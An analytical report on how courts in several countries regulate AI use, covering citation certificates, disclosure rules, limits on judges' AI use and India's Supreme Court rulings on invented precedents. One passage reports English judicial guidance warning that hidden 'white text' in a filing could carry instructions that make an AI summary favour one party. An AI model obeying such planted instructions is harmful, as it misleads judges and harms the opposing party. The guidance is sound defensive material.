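The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) soon replaced both orders with a single statewide rule, issued on 28 May in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. In an accompanying order, it called the local requirements reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of different obligations. Florida's courts may no longer impose their own rules on disclosing AI use or certifying accuracy, but they can still teach people about AI and warn them about sanctions.

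Since 15 June, everyone who signs a filing in Florida, with or without a lawyer's licence, has represented four things:

1. They have read the document.
2. To the best of their knowledge, information and belief, there are good grounds to support it.
3. They are not filing it to cause delay.
4. The legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited".

The fourth is new, and it does not mention AI. The phrase "to the best of their knowledge" qualifies only the second, so read literally, a signer breaches the fourth even after checking every case in a reliable database, if that database happens to contain an error. This is stricter than Rule 11's standard of reasonable inquiry. Judges can soften the effect because sanctions are optional, and they must give the signer notice and a chance to be heard before imposing one. The listed sanctions range from a reprimand to contempt and dismissal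 of the case.

The meaning of "accurately cited" is less clear. A lawyer who gives the right name, page and quotation for a case that does not support the argument has arguably cited it accurately, so a judge might have to rely on the older requirement of good grounds. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a more explicit Texas proposal, under which signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

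Ontario's civil procedure rules also require a certificate of authenticity with every factum, or written argument, whether or not the writer used AI, according to Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*. Connecticut's judges imposed a duty that applies only to AI output. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that lawyers and self-represented parties must independently verify the citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces for them, and that a breach could end their case.

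The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel combines the two approaches. Parties must verify everything they submit, whether or not they used AI. If a document is inaccurate because of the "apparent use" of generative AI, the panel will strike it and give the party 14 days to file a corrected one. The word "apparent" means the judges don't have to prove where the mistake came from, and the 14 days allow someone who made an honest mistake to continue with the case.

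| Rule | When it applies | What the filer must do | Listed consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, draft regulation 43 | A party uses an AI tool to prepare or submit material | Declare the use of AI | Any order the court thinks fit, if the material is false |
| Tenth Circuit, from 2027 | A filing uses AI | Certify that a person verified the authorities and quotations | Waived issue, struck document, lost appeal, fine, fees |
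| New York, optional model rule | A filer uses an AI tool | Review the paper and certify that it contains nothing fabricated | Sanction or other remedial action |
| Florida, Rule 2.515 | Every filing | Represent that the authorities exist and are accurately cited | Reprimand, contempt, struck document, dismissal, costs, fees |

### Are the special rules redundant?

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, planned an AI rule before the Tenth Circuit did. InternetUA reports that the Fifth Circuit dropped its plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were sufficient.

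The objectors had a good point about the duty itself, because a lawyer who cites an invented case in a federal trial court has probably already breached Rule 11 and a professional code. But a certificate can change what a judge has to establish. Under Rule 11, the judge must decide whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable. For a breach of candour, the judge must decide whether the lawyer knew the case was false.

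Someone who certifies that they have "independently verified" the citations in a filing is describing their own conduct, and they know whether they opened the cases. If they didn't open them, the certificate is knowingly false, even if they believed every case was real. Schwartz's professed trust in ChatGPT would not have excused a false certificate.

Under Florida's new wording, the signer instead makes a claim about the cases themselves, so a judge who cannot find a case in the law reports has good evidence of a breach without asking how the signer worked or whether AI was involved. However, the judge would learn less about whether the signer had lied. Florida's approach therefore suits ordinary carelessness, while a certificate of personal verification makes dishonesty easier to punish.

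A certificate also does not ensure that a lawyer has read the cited cases. LoDuca signed a sworn declaration in *Mata* without reading the cases, and a lawyer who pastes the same certificate into every brief may soon pay it as little attention.

People who represent themselves have more to gain from a special rule because, as Liu and colleagues note, they often don't know that AI can invent a case. New York's model rule warns them that AI can generate "fictitious citations to authority". Florida's rule requires the cases they cite to exist but doesn't include this warning, so they may not realise that cases supplied by ChatGPT could be invented. The Florida court's decision to leave room for education is therefore important. Macintosh Zheng praises the guidance from Canada's Social Security Tribunal, which tells people to search for each case in a legal database and explains that a case they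 can't find may not exist.

Critics also say that rules about AI go out of date, and the Canadian notice supports this criticism. In 2024 Diner gave legal research software as an example of technology that lawyers did not need to declare, because the notice covered only generative AI. Williams points out that the research platforms lawyers use every day now contain generative AI. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a US federal case from October 2026 in which the writer of some filings admitted relying on Westlaw's AI tool for statements of law without checking them. A Canadian lawyer who used the same tool could reasonably be unsure whether to declare it. Florida's rule avoids this problem because nobody has to decide what counts as AI.

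A further drawback is that the rules vary between courts. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes one court rule that made lawyers explain in detail how they had verified an AI tool's output, while the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan warned lawyers that generative AI may be inaccurate. New York's state courts have reduced the variation by recommending a single text, but each court can still decide whether to adopt it. In Canada, the Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board asks for one sentence stating that AI was used, whereas the Alberta Utilities Commission asks filers to identify every paragraph involved and explain how they used AI in it.

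AI rules still vary within the Fifth Circuit's region despite its decision. The Eastern District of Texas, a trial court whose rulings are appealed to the Fifth Circuit, has its own AI rule and planned to amend it, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

### How many people declared their use of AI?

Canada's Federal Court has published figures that indicate how well disclosure works in practice. By November 2024, more than ten months after the notice, it had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. Diner expected 24,000 cases by the end of the year and was certain that more than two had involved AI.

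Canada's Federal Court received "only three or four" AI declarations in almost 28,000 filings in 2024, Chief Justice Paul Crampton said in a podcast summarised in CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. That is about one in every 7,000 to 9,000 filings. The rate per document was probably even lower, because the 28,000 appear to be cases. The court's online portal received 15,385 submissions in a single October, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Meeting of Federal Court with CBA*.

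Crampton suggested three explanations: people were not using AI to draft their submissions, did not know about the notice or were deliberately ignoring it. Nalini Reddy, who represented immigration lawyers at the meeting, favoured the first. Many lawyers at a recent conference had reported using AI, but she was confident most of them used it outside litigation, such as for letters supporting visa applications. The Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the court had received four or five declarations by the following May, although more than half of those at an immigration meeting had said they used AI.

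Reddy's explanation is plausible for some lawyers, but it would have to account for nearly all of the missing declarations. If 1 percent of the 28,000 filings in 2024 contained AI-generated content, the court should have received 280 declarations. Four declarations would be a compliance rate of 1.4 percent. Williams cites a study of 1,600 American federal complaints in which detection software flagged roughly 1 percent of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18 percent in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, and Canadian filings may differ, but these figures suggest that 1 percent is not too high an estimate.

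People also had little reason to declare. In May 2024 the court promised that its judges would not hold a declaration against anyone. But Crampton explained that a declaration might lead other parties to examine each citation much more carefully. Even a lawyer who had checked everything would gain nothing from this scrutiny, and lawyers who had checked nothing had more reason to avoid it. The risk of being caught was low, because undeclared AI use usually comes to light only when the document contains a mistake, and by then the court is dealing with a more serious breach than the missing declaration.

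The court has since become stricter. By May 2025 one of its associate judges had dealt with fabricated case law, and the minutes record a warning that failure to declare AI use could lead to sanctions. Macintosh Zheng favours keeping disclosure but removing the disadvantages of being honest about AI use. He recommends that every court promise not to draw an adverse inference from a declaration and give people a way to correct their own errors. The Federal Court had already made that promise when it counted the three or four declarations, so the promise alone is unlikely to be enough.

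Disclosure rules remain uncommon in Canada. When Macintosh Zheng surveyed 249 courts and tribunals in July 2026, 167 had no AI policy and only 19 required parties to disclose their use of AI. The Supreme Court of Yukon, which in 2023 was one of the first to require disclosure, added a certification duty in 2026.

A certification rule that covers only AI-assisted filings could fail in the same way as the Canadian notice. The filer decides whether the rule applies, so a lawyer who hides AI use can avoid signing the certificate. The Tenth Circuit can impose harsher penalties than a missing declaration has so far drawn in Canada, but it will still rely on filers to admit they used AI or on someone to find their mistakes. Ontario and Florida do not rely on that admission because their requirements apply to everyone.

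### Do the rules reduce false citations?

No study appears to have compared false citations in courts with and without special AI rules. A simple count would be misleading because courts often write these rules after an embarrassing case, as the Tenth Circuit did, and their judges may then look harder for false citations. A court with a rule could therefore report more of them even if the rule worked.

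In early 2026, some Florida trial courts had AI orders and others did not, which created conditions close to a fair test of the orders. Researchers could still compare filings from those months in both groups, checking every citation instead of counting only the errors that judges noticed. The comparison would be limited because the Seventh Circuit's order was in force for only about four months.

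Sources also disagree about whether hallucination cases are increasing. Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who tracks these cases worldwide, has found fewer this year and credits greater awareness and better models. *Commit or Abstain?* describes the number of cases as still growing, with 1,264 of the 2,203 matters in one public tracker dating from 2026. If Charlotin is right, false citations may fall in the Tenth Circuit after January 2027 whether or not its new rule has any effect. To attribute a fall to the rule, researchers would need to find a larger drop there than in appeals courts without such a rule.

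## What must judges and court staff do when they use AI?

Courts have also set rules for their own use of AI. Most of these rules ban AI from deciding cases and require somebody to check whatever it supplies to the person who decides. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, set out this ban by making judicial power the exclusive responsibility of the courts and guaranteeing access to a human judge.

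A judge can break either rule while obeying the other. Suppose a judge asks a chatbot which side should win, confirms that every case it cites is genuine and adopts its answer. The judge has checked the output but let the software decide. Another judge decides alone but skips the check, pasting in three precedents that a chatbot invented to support the result. The second mistake is easier to discover because anyone can look up the precedents cited in the ruling, while a ruling that adopts a chatbot's conclusion can look like any other.

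### The ban and the duty in India's draft

Regulation 4 of the Supreme Court of India's draft regulations sets out the ban as a principle. AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", AI systems may only assist, and only judicial officers can determine questions of law, fact and justice.

Regulation 20 applies this principle by barring judges from reaching a judgment, order or finding through "Algorithmic Decision-Making alone", or solely on the basis of AI-generated material. AI output on questions of adjudication or sentencing is advisory, and a judge must evaluate it independently.

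The draft's definition of algorithmic decision-making includes using an algorithm's output to inform part of a decision, so the word "alone" in regulation 20 lets a judge rely on AI as long as something else contributes. A judge who reads an AI-drafted order for two minutes and signs it could claim to have made the decision, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

The ban on risk scoring is stricter. Risk scoring means using AI to give a person a score or category that estimates how likely they are to do something, such as commit another offence or miss a court date. Courts could not use it for any purpose, including deciding bail or judging whether a witness is credible, even if a human reviewed the score. This ban should also be easier to enforce, because an inspector can check for scoring software without asking how a judge reasoned.

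Another prohibition may be too wide. Regulation 20(1)(e) would bar any "opaque, or unexplainable" AI system from court work that may materially affect someone's rights or liberty. The draft describes a black box as a system, typically one that uses deep learning, whose decisions nobody can explain by reference to identifiable rules. Large language models fit that description, yet regulation 19 would permit AI for legal research and for summarising documents. Regulation 7 would restrict opaque systems only in high-risk applications. The final version needs to resolve this conflict, because a chief justice can relax other parts of the regulations but nobody can relax the prohibitions in regulation 20.

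Under regulation 19, courts need written approval for each use of AI, and nominated officers must supervise and verify it. A designated officer must also certify that an AI transcript of a hearing is accurate, and a person must compare an AI translation with the original. Legal research requires only the general supervision and verification, although it is the use most likely to put an invented case in front of a judge.

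Regulation 12 requires stronger safeguards, including a human in the loop and independent oversight, where AI poses a higher risk to someone's liberty or rights, or to the integrity of a ruling. Regulation 8(1) makes the officer who takes a decision exclusively accountable for it. The officer cannot blame hallucination or the opacity of a black box for a "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful decision".

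### When an Indian official could skip the check

The draft's definition of human-in-the-loop makes verification mandatory, but regulation 8(3) requires only "reasonable care" to verify AI output before anyone uses it. It also contains two exceptions.

One exception would let staff use a tool for purely administrative work without verifying each output. The court's AI Secretariat, an office that supports its AI committee, would first have to certify that the tool is reliable. This is reasonable for software that fills in standard forms, although certification based on a tool's general record won't reveal an error in a particular document, such as the wrong hearing date on a summons.

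The other exception is much broader. The officer responsible for using an AI tool may "dispense with the requirement of verification" for reasons recorded in writing. The draft does not list acceptable reasons or require anyone else to approve them, and the exception is not limited to administrative work.

Suppose a court officer runs an AI search an hour before a bail hearing, records "urgent hearing, no time to verify" and gives the judge five precedents, one of which does not exist. The officer appears to have complied with regulation 8(3). The judge may still have to evaluate the list independently under regulation 20, but it is unclear whether a list of precedents counts as output on an adjudicative question. If the judge relies on the invented case, it will appear in the ruling, and regulation 8(1) will make the judge accountable for the decision even though the draft excused the officer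 from checking.

Some flexibility makes sense, because staff would waste time checking a translation of a routine adjournment notice as carefully as one of a murder confession. Regulation 12 also says that AI use should be proportionate to the task and its risks. But the drafters could keep that flexibility and still require staff to check anything a judge will rely on in a ruling. They could also require the officer to tell the judge when nobody has checked the material.

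The draft's remedies mostly concern the ban. Each breach of regulation 20 must be reported to the AI Secretariat, and the AI committee can then order remedial measures, such as suspending the system. A party harmed by a prohibited use can apply to the court that used it. Neither remedy covers a failure to verify under regulation 8(3) or sets a penalty for the official involved. Other law still applies, including the Bangalore Principles, an international code of judicial conduct.

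### Binding rules and advice elsewhere

The High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, issued a policy on AI use in July 2025. It covers trial judges in the district judiciary, which sits below the High Court, and the staff who assist them. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reports that these judges may not use AI to arrive at findings, reliefs, orders or judgments under any circumstances.

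The policy also requires an audit log of every use of AI, listing the tool and the steps taken to verify its output, according to Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025). A superior who receives a complaint can therefore ask to see how the user checked the output. Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) reports that violations carry penalties. The High Court is well placed to impose them because India's constitution gives it control over the district courts.

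The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also sets mandatory requirements for all judges and other employees. Universidad de los Andes' database summary of the same title describes a ban on using AI for judicial decisions, compulsory training, and a list of permitted AI services with the uses allowed for each. However, the State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which is separate from the court administration, is responsible for disciplining judges.

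The US federal judiciary has so far favored advice over binding rules. On 31 July 2025 it sent all its courts interim guidance, which the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) described to the Senate as "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that users independently verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. A judge who ignores these recommendations breaks no rule, but the guidance reminds judges that they are accountable for work done with AI.

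The judiciary did not publish this guidance, so litigants could learn its contents only from the letter to the Senate. InternetUA, drawing on Reuters, reported in September 2026 that the judiciary's AI task force had made 30 recommendations and might present more work within a year.

Guidance for England's judges is more firmly worded. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells them to check any information from an AI tool before relying on it and to always read the underlying documents. Judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and should discuss AI use with their clerks and assistants. The guidance describes AI as potentially useful for summaries but a poor way to find new law that a judge can't verify independently.

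It also warns judges about "white text", text that a computer can read but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white background. A party could use it to hide instructions in a document so that an AI summary favours that party. A judge who reads the original won't see the hidden text but may notice that the summary is wrong.

English judges generally don't have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, so the parties may never learn that a judge used AI. The guidance also sets no penalties.

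In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* added expectations for how the courts adopt and oversee AI. It requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). AI may not decide a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion (Scottish Legal News, *England*).

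The statement limits judges to approved tools that keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. The court administration can partly enforce this limit by controlling which software runs on work computers, but it can't easily tell whether a judge has read an AI summary carefully. Disabling web access helps protect confidential material, but it also stops the tools from searching public databases of judgments. That matters less for transcribing hearings, building chronologies and similar uses the judiciary has tested so far than it would for legal research.

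In decision T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court applied the ban to a ruling by a judge in Cartagena. The judge had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for therapy, and had included the answers in his ruling in the child's favour. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had used ChatGPT only after reaching and justifying his decision. It also set out principles for judges, including transparency, verification and human control, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which it did in December 2024.

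The Cartagena judge quoted ChatGPT openly, which made his ruling easier to review. If a judge hides their use of AI, another court can only guess from the text whether the judge consulted it before or after making up their mind.

Brazil has tried to solve this problem with automatic records. Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, allows judges to use generative AI as an aid but not as an autonomous decision-maker. Judges can choose whether to disclose this use in a ruling, but the court's internal system must record it for monitoring and possible audits. The council can also discipline judges who break the rule. Its authority covers every Brazilian court except the Supreme Federal Court.

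| Rules | Binding? | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| India, draft regulations | Not yet | Suspension of the AI system, or an order for a party harmed by a prohibited use |
| Kerala policy | Yes, for district judges and their staff | Penalties |
| US federal interim guidance | No | No penalty of its own |
| New York policy | Yes, for all state judges and court employees | Discipline, which for judges belongs to a separate commission |
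| English judicial guidance | No, though judges remain personally responsible | No penalty of its own |
| Colombia, T-323 | Yes, on due process | A higher court can overturn the ruling |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Yes, except for the highest court | Discipline by the National Council of Justice |

### The European Union's rules for judges' AI tools

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI largely as a product, so many of its duties fall on developers before a judge sees any output. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Software for purely administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments, is outside this category. A developer can also argue that a tool is outside it because the tool performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This could become an important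 loophole, because most legal research is preparation for a decision.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and spot when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs
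- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it

Under Article 26, a court that uses such a system must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These provisions come closer than the Indian definition to requiring a reviewer who can catch a mistake. But a button that stops the software won't help a judge who has no reason to suspect that a quotation is false.

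Regulators can fine a developer that breaks its duties under the Act up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher), but their supervision may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. It is also unclear how far the high-risk rules apply when a judge types a question into ChatGPT, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its developer intended, and OpenAI designed ChatGPT for general use.

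These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this category of system, partly because the technical standards that developers need in order to comply were not ready. National rules and ordinary judicial duties will have to cover the period until then.

### The orders that Neals and Wingate withdrew

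Two American cases show in unusual detail how AI errors get into rulings. Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Judges Neals and Wingate on 6 October 2025 about the rulings they had withdrawn that summer. Both replied within about two weeks.

Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the shareholder lawsuit without asking permission or telling anyone. His chambers (a judge's office and staff) already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had communicated the ban only orally. The intern's law school also prohibited such use.

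Wingate's order had paused a Mississippi law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to Mississippi Today's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025). Wingate (2025) told the Senate that his clerk had used Perplexity only as a "foundational drafting assistant", to bring together public information from the case file. In a speech that the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley said the order named people who were not parties, misquoted the statute, cited evidence that did not exist and referred to sworn declarations by people who had not appeared in the case.

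Neals and Wingate each said that an early draft had reached the docket, the court's official record, before the usual review. In both chambers, that review includes a check with citation software. Wingate called the mistake "a lapse in human oversight". Neither judge said how an unreviewed draft reached the docket or whether he had read it himself.

Neals responded by putting his ban in writing and strengthening his review process. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. His staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft.

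Printing the cases is a good way to stop invented ones, since nobody can print a case that isn't in Westlaw. It also helps the judge check quotations. But it would not have caught most of the errors Grassley listed, which concerned the parties, the evidence and a statute. The second clerk has to compare the draft with the case file to find those. Both rulings were docketed without a review that already existed, so an additional review helps only if nobody can docket a ruling until that review is complete.

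Other judges and law professors, who see more to gain from embracing the technology, have criticized Neals's ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). A written ban makes it harder for an intern to claim ignorance, but this intern had already ignored two bans, and a ban doesn't help a reviewer notice a false quotation. The scope of a ban is also difficult to define. Neals exempts ordinary research tools because their AI features are unavoidable, and both judges acknowledged that their citation-checking software contains AI, so their clerks have to verify its results.

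The judges were slower to explain themselves to the parties and the public. In August, Wingate described the mistakes as "clerical", and Reuters reported that he wouldn't explain his error-ridden ruling in a Mississippi civil rights case. The report is cited in *A Code of Artificial Conduct*, a law review article about New York's policy. Neals wrote in a footnote to his final opinion that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft, but the footnote didn't mention ChatGPT. Both judges removed the faulty rulings from public view and told the Senate that they didn't want people to cite them.

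### Why the rules are harder to enforce against judges

When a lawyer files a brief, the other side can check it before the judge relies on it. Nobody outside chambers normally sees a draft ruling, so the parties can look for errors only once the ruling is in force. Wingate replaced the Mississippi order after three days, and the New Jersey opinion stood for about three weeks before a lawyer reported the errors.

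In both cases, lawyers for the losing side found the mistakes. The winning side has less reason to look for errors, and a losing party without a lawyer may not know how to find them. Grassley pointed out that these cases involved parties with the money and legal talent to push back, and feared that the truth might never have emerged if the affected party had been poor or self-represented.

Confidentiality makes it harder to investigate how a judge used AI. Judges keep their drafts and discussions private so that they can test an argument, change their minds and hear frank disagreement from their clerks. India's draft prohibits any use of AI that may compromise the confidentiality of judicial deliberations. But the same confidentiality can prevent an investigator from seeing what a judge typed into a chatbot or how much of the answer ended up in the ruling.

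Records can reduce this problem without opening every deliberation to the public. The law firm Cruz Marcelo describes a framework for the Philippine courts under which a disclosure of AI use must identify the tool, its version and purpose, how much the person used it, and how a human oversaw it. The person must also confirm that the AI output has been preserved for a possible inquiry. An investigator could then compare that output with the ruling. Automatic records like those Brazil requires are harder to evade than logs that staff fill in, but neither would necessarily reveal an intern who secretly uses ChatGPT on a private phone.

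Judicial independence limits how judges can be disciplined, even when the facts are known. US federal judges hold office during good behaviour, and only Congress can remove them, through impeachment. Anyone can file a complaint under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980, but the chief judge of the region's appeals court can dismiss a complaint that is directly related to the merits of a ruling. If a complaint succeeds, a council of judges can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. In England, the office that investigates judicial conduct does not deal with complaints about judges' decisions. In India, judges of the High Courts and Supreme Court can be removed only through Parliament.

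These procedures mainly address misconduct such as corruption, bias or abusive behaviour. Legal systems normally leave mistakes in a ruling to appeal courts, because judges who could lose their jobs over an error might avoid unpopular decisions. An appeal can correct a ruling, including one that cites invented precedents (a problem Indian courts have had to consider), but it does not punish the judge who failed to check them.

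There is a reasonable argument for treating serious or repeated failures to check as misconduct. Judges may honestly disagree about whether a statute gives a council a duty or a discretion, and a judge should not face discipline for choosing the losing interpretation. But another person can check whether a cited case exists without second-guessing the judge's legal opinions. A disciplinary rule limited to invented cases and quotations would therefore threaten judicial independence much less than a rule against getting the law wrong. It would still need to distinguish a careless judge from one whose staff hid their use of AI.

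A judge can already discipline staff, but the public may not learn how. Neals and Wingate both wrote that they had taken appropriate action over the intern and the clerk, but neither said what it was. Grassley compared this with the treatment of lawyers, who can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. He noted that in a case assigned to one of the two judges, a magistrate judge had publicly criticised a lawyer for using AI in a brief.

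Senator Grassley had to write letters to get an explanation that the litigants had not received. But he could ask only because the errors had already become public, and he warned that Congress would step in if the judiciary did not fix the problem. If politicians regularly used that kind of pressure, judges would have to answer to them for their rulings, which judicial independence is meant to prevent.

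## What did India's Supreme Court mean by zero tolerance?

Appeal courts normally overturn a decision only if a mistake affected the result. But in July 2026, the Supreme Court of India ruled in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* that a decision cannot stand if any precedent invented by AI went into it, whether or not that precedent changed the outcome.

Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe, who decided the case, called this approach "zero tolerance". The Court has since applied it firmly to decisions, but much less so to the people who write them or cite fake cases.

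### Six false authorities in an insolvency case

Jammu and Kashmir Bank lent money to a utilities company, and Essel Infraprojects guaranteed the loans. When the borrower stopped paying, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to start insolvency proceedings against Essel. The tribunal agreed in August 2024. It appointed an insolvency professional and declared a moratorium, which largely freezes legal claims against a company.

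Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed, arguing that a corporate restructuring had moved Essel's liabilities to another company and that the bank had given up the guarantee, because a renewed loan letter from 2017 did not mention it. The appeal tribunal rejected both arguments in September 2025. Its judgment repeated a list of six Supreme Court decisions that the Mumbai tribunal had relied on.

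When the case reached the Supreme Court, Singh's lawyer, Madhavi Divan, began by pointing out that these authorities were false and probably AI-generated. Nobody disputed that they were false, and the two judges looked up all six.

| Case as the tribunal cited it | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure* | The citation belongs to a different case, and the quoted paragraph does not exist |
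| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India* | The citation is correct, but the paragraph does not exist |
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* | The citation does not exist |
| *V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications* | The citation does not exist |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* | The citation is correct, but the paragraph does not exist |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India* | The citation does not exist |

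Anyone could have caught all six of these errors without a difficult reading of the law, four by looking up the citations and two by comparing the quoted paragraphs with the judgments.

The bank swore in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The judgment records no explanation from the tribunal's members. The judges also observed that courts "implicitly trust lawyers" when they cite precedents, and that verifying every one would be a hardship. That is true, but if the affidavit is right, no lawyer had cited the false authorities in this case, and the appeal tribunal's mistake was to trust another tribunal.

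The Supreme Court set aside both rulings and sent the bank's application back to the Mumbai tribunal, to be decided within two weeks if possible. It expressed no opinion on whether Essel still owed the money.

### What the Court held

The judges made four separate rulings about fake precedents:

1. An advocate who cites AI-generated precedents without verifying them commits misconduct.
2. A judge who relies on fake or hallucinated material as precedent commits "a serious lapse".
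3. A decision that relies on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law". Courts must set it aside even if only "an iota" entered the decision-making process, and regardless of whether its bearing on the decision was direct or indirect.
4. The Bar Council of India, the national regulator of lawyers, must form a committee on the problem. It must then prescribe a guiding principle and the disciplinary action that will follow a violation.

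The first holding is stricter than the American duty of candour, because an Indian advocate who believes a fake case is real still commits misconduct by failing to check it. The Court did not explain how thorough the check must be. It also referred only to AI-generated precedents, so an advocate who copied an invented case from a colleague's old brief might argue that the ruling doesn't apply.

The judges attached no consequence to their second holding. They acknowledged that "consequential action" must follow a prohibition, but the action they ordered concerned only lawyers. They did not ask anyone to investigate the tribunal's members, nor did they require different members to rehear the case.

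The Court's zero tolerance applies to fake precedents, not to AI itself. The Court said its ruling had no bearing on "the rightful use of AI" and wrote approvingly of Garfield Law, an AI-driven law firm that England's solicitors' regulator authorised in 2025. Garfield's system cannot propose case law, because the regulator considers that high-risk for a language model. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces. The Indian judges wanted a similar arrangement in court, with "a human in the loop at every stage".

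The judges compared fake precedents to a release of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. The comparison is excessive, but it helps to explain the third holding. They thought of a fake case as a contaminant that spoils whatever it enters, even if most of the rest is sound.

### From caution to zero tolerance

The Court had been more lenient seven months earlier. In December 2025, a litigant filed an AI-drafted response containing hundreds of invented cases. This was the first such misuse detected in the Supreme Court, according to caalley's *Fake cases, twisted verdicts as petitioner files 'AI reply'* (2025), a news item on an accountants' website. The judges said they could not brush the matter aside, but they went on to hear the case on its merits.

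The next case involved a judge's own research. In a property dispute in the state of Andhra Pradesh, a trial court appointed a lawyer to inspect the land and report on its physical features. The defendants, Gummadi Usha Rani and another person, objected to the report. The trial judge dismissed their objections in August 2025, citing four precedents that did not exist.

The defendants took this to the Andhra Pradesh High Court, which asked the judge for an explanation. The judge admitted using an AI tool, said it was in good faith and promised to be more careful. Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound* reports that the High Court warned courts to verify AI output but let the order stand. It reasoned that the trial judge had applied the law correctly, since an inspection report is only a piece of evidence and the defendants could still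 challenge it at trial by cross-examining its author.

In the Supreme Court of India, Justices Narasimha and Aradhe took a different view. On 27 February, in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), they declared that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that legal consequences would follow. They stopped the trial court from acting on the inspection report while the case was pending. They also asked India's two most senior government lawyers and the Bar Council to respond, and appointed a senior advocate, Shyam Divan, to assist the court.

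The order in *Gummadi* was preliminary, and it is unclear how the case ended. LiveLaw reported that at a later hearing the Court urged the Bar Council to form an expert panel. The same two judges answered the case's main question in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, without mentioning *Gummadi*. They also softened their language about judges. In February they had called a judge's decision based on fake cases misconduct, but in July they used that word only for advocates and called a judge's reliance on such material a serious lapse. They did not explain the change. It matters because misconduct is a ground for discipline and a "lapse" may not be.

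Another two Supreme Court judges had meanwhile combined a stern warning with a mild outcome. The Bombay High Court had criticised a company, Heart and Soul Entertainment, in a rent dispute that involved AI-generated citations. On 20 March, Justices Rajesh Bindal and Vijay Bishnoi removed that criticism from the record, according to Supreme Today's *Supreme Court Sounds Alarm on AI's Fake Judgment Menace*. LiveLaw's *Menace Of Citing AI-Generated Fake Judgments Rampant* reports that they did so "as a matter of indulgence", while warning that the menace was now rampant in courts throughout the world.

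### When the fake case made no difference

The Andhra Pradesh High Court had applied the ordinary approach to legal error. Under section 99 of India's Code of Civil Procedure, an appeal court generally may not reverse a civil judgment because of a mistake that affects neither the merits nor the court's jurisdiction. Without such a rule, parties would have to repeat trials because of mistakes that didn't affect the outcome.

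The Supreme Court still follows similar reasoning in other cases, even where someone's liberty is involved. In August 2026, a month after *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, it considered whether the police had properly told Sonam Raghuvanshi, a murder suspect, why they were arresting her. According to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Weekly Roundup* (2026), the Court said that an arrest is invalid if the police give no grounds, but that if they give inadequate grounds, a court must ask whether this prejudiced the suspect. It set aside her bail.

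Suppose a judge cites twelve real cases and an invented one, and the invented case supports a principle that both sides accept. The judgment would stand under the ordinary approach, but the "iota" rule would require an appeal court to set it aside and the parties to start again.

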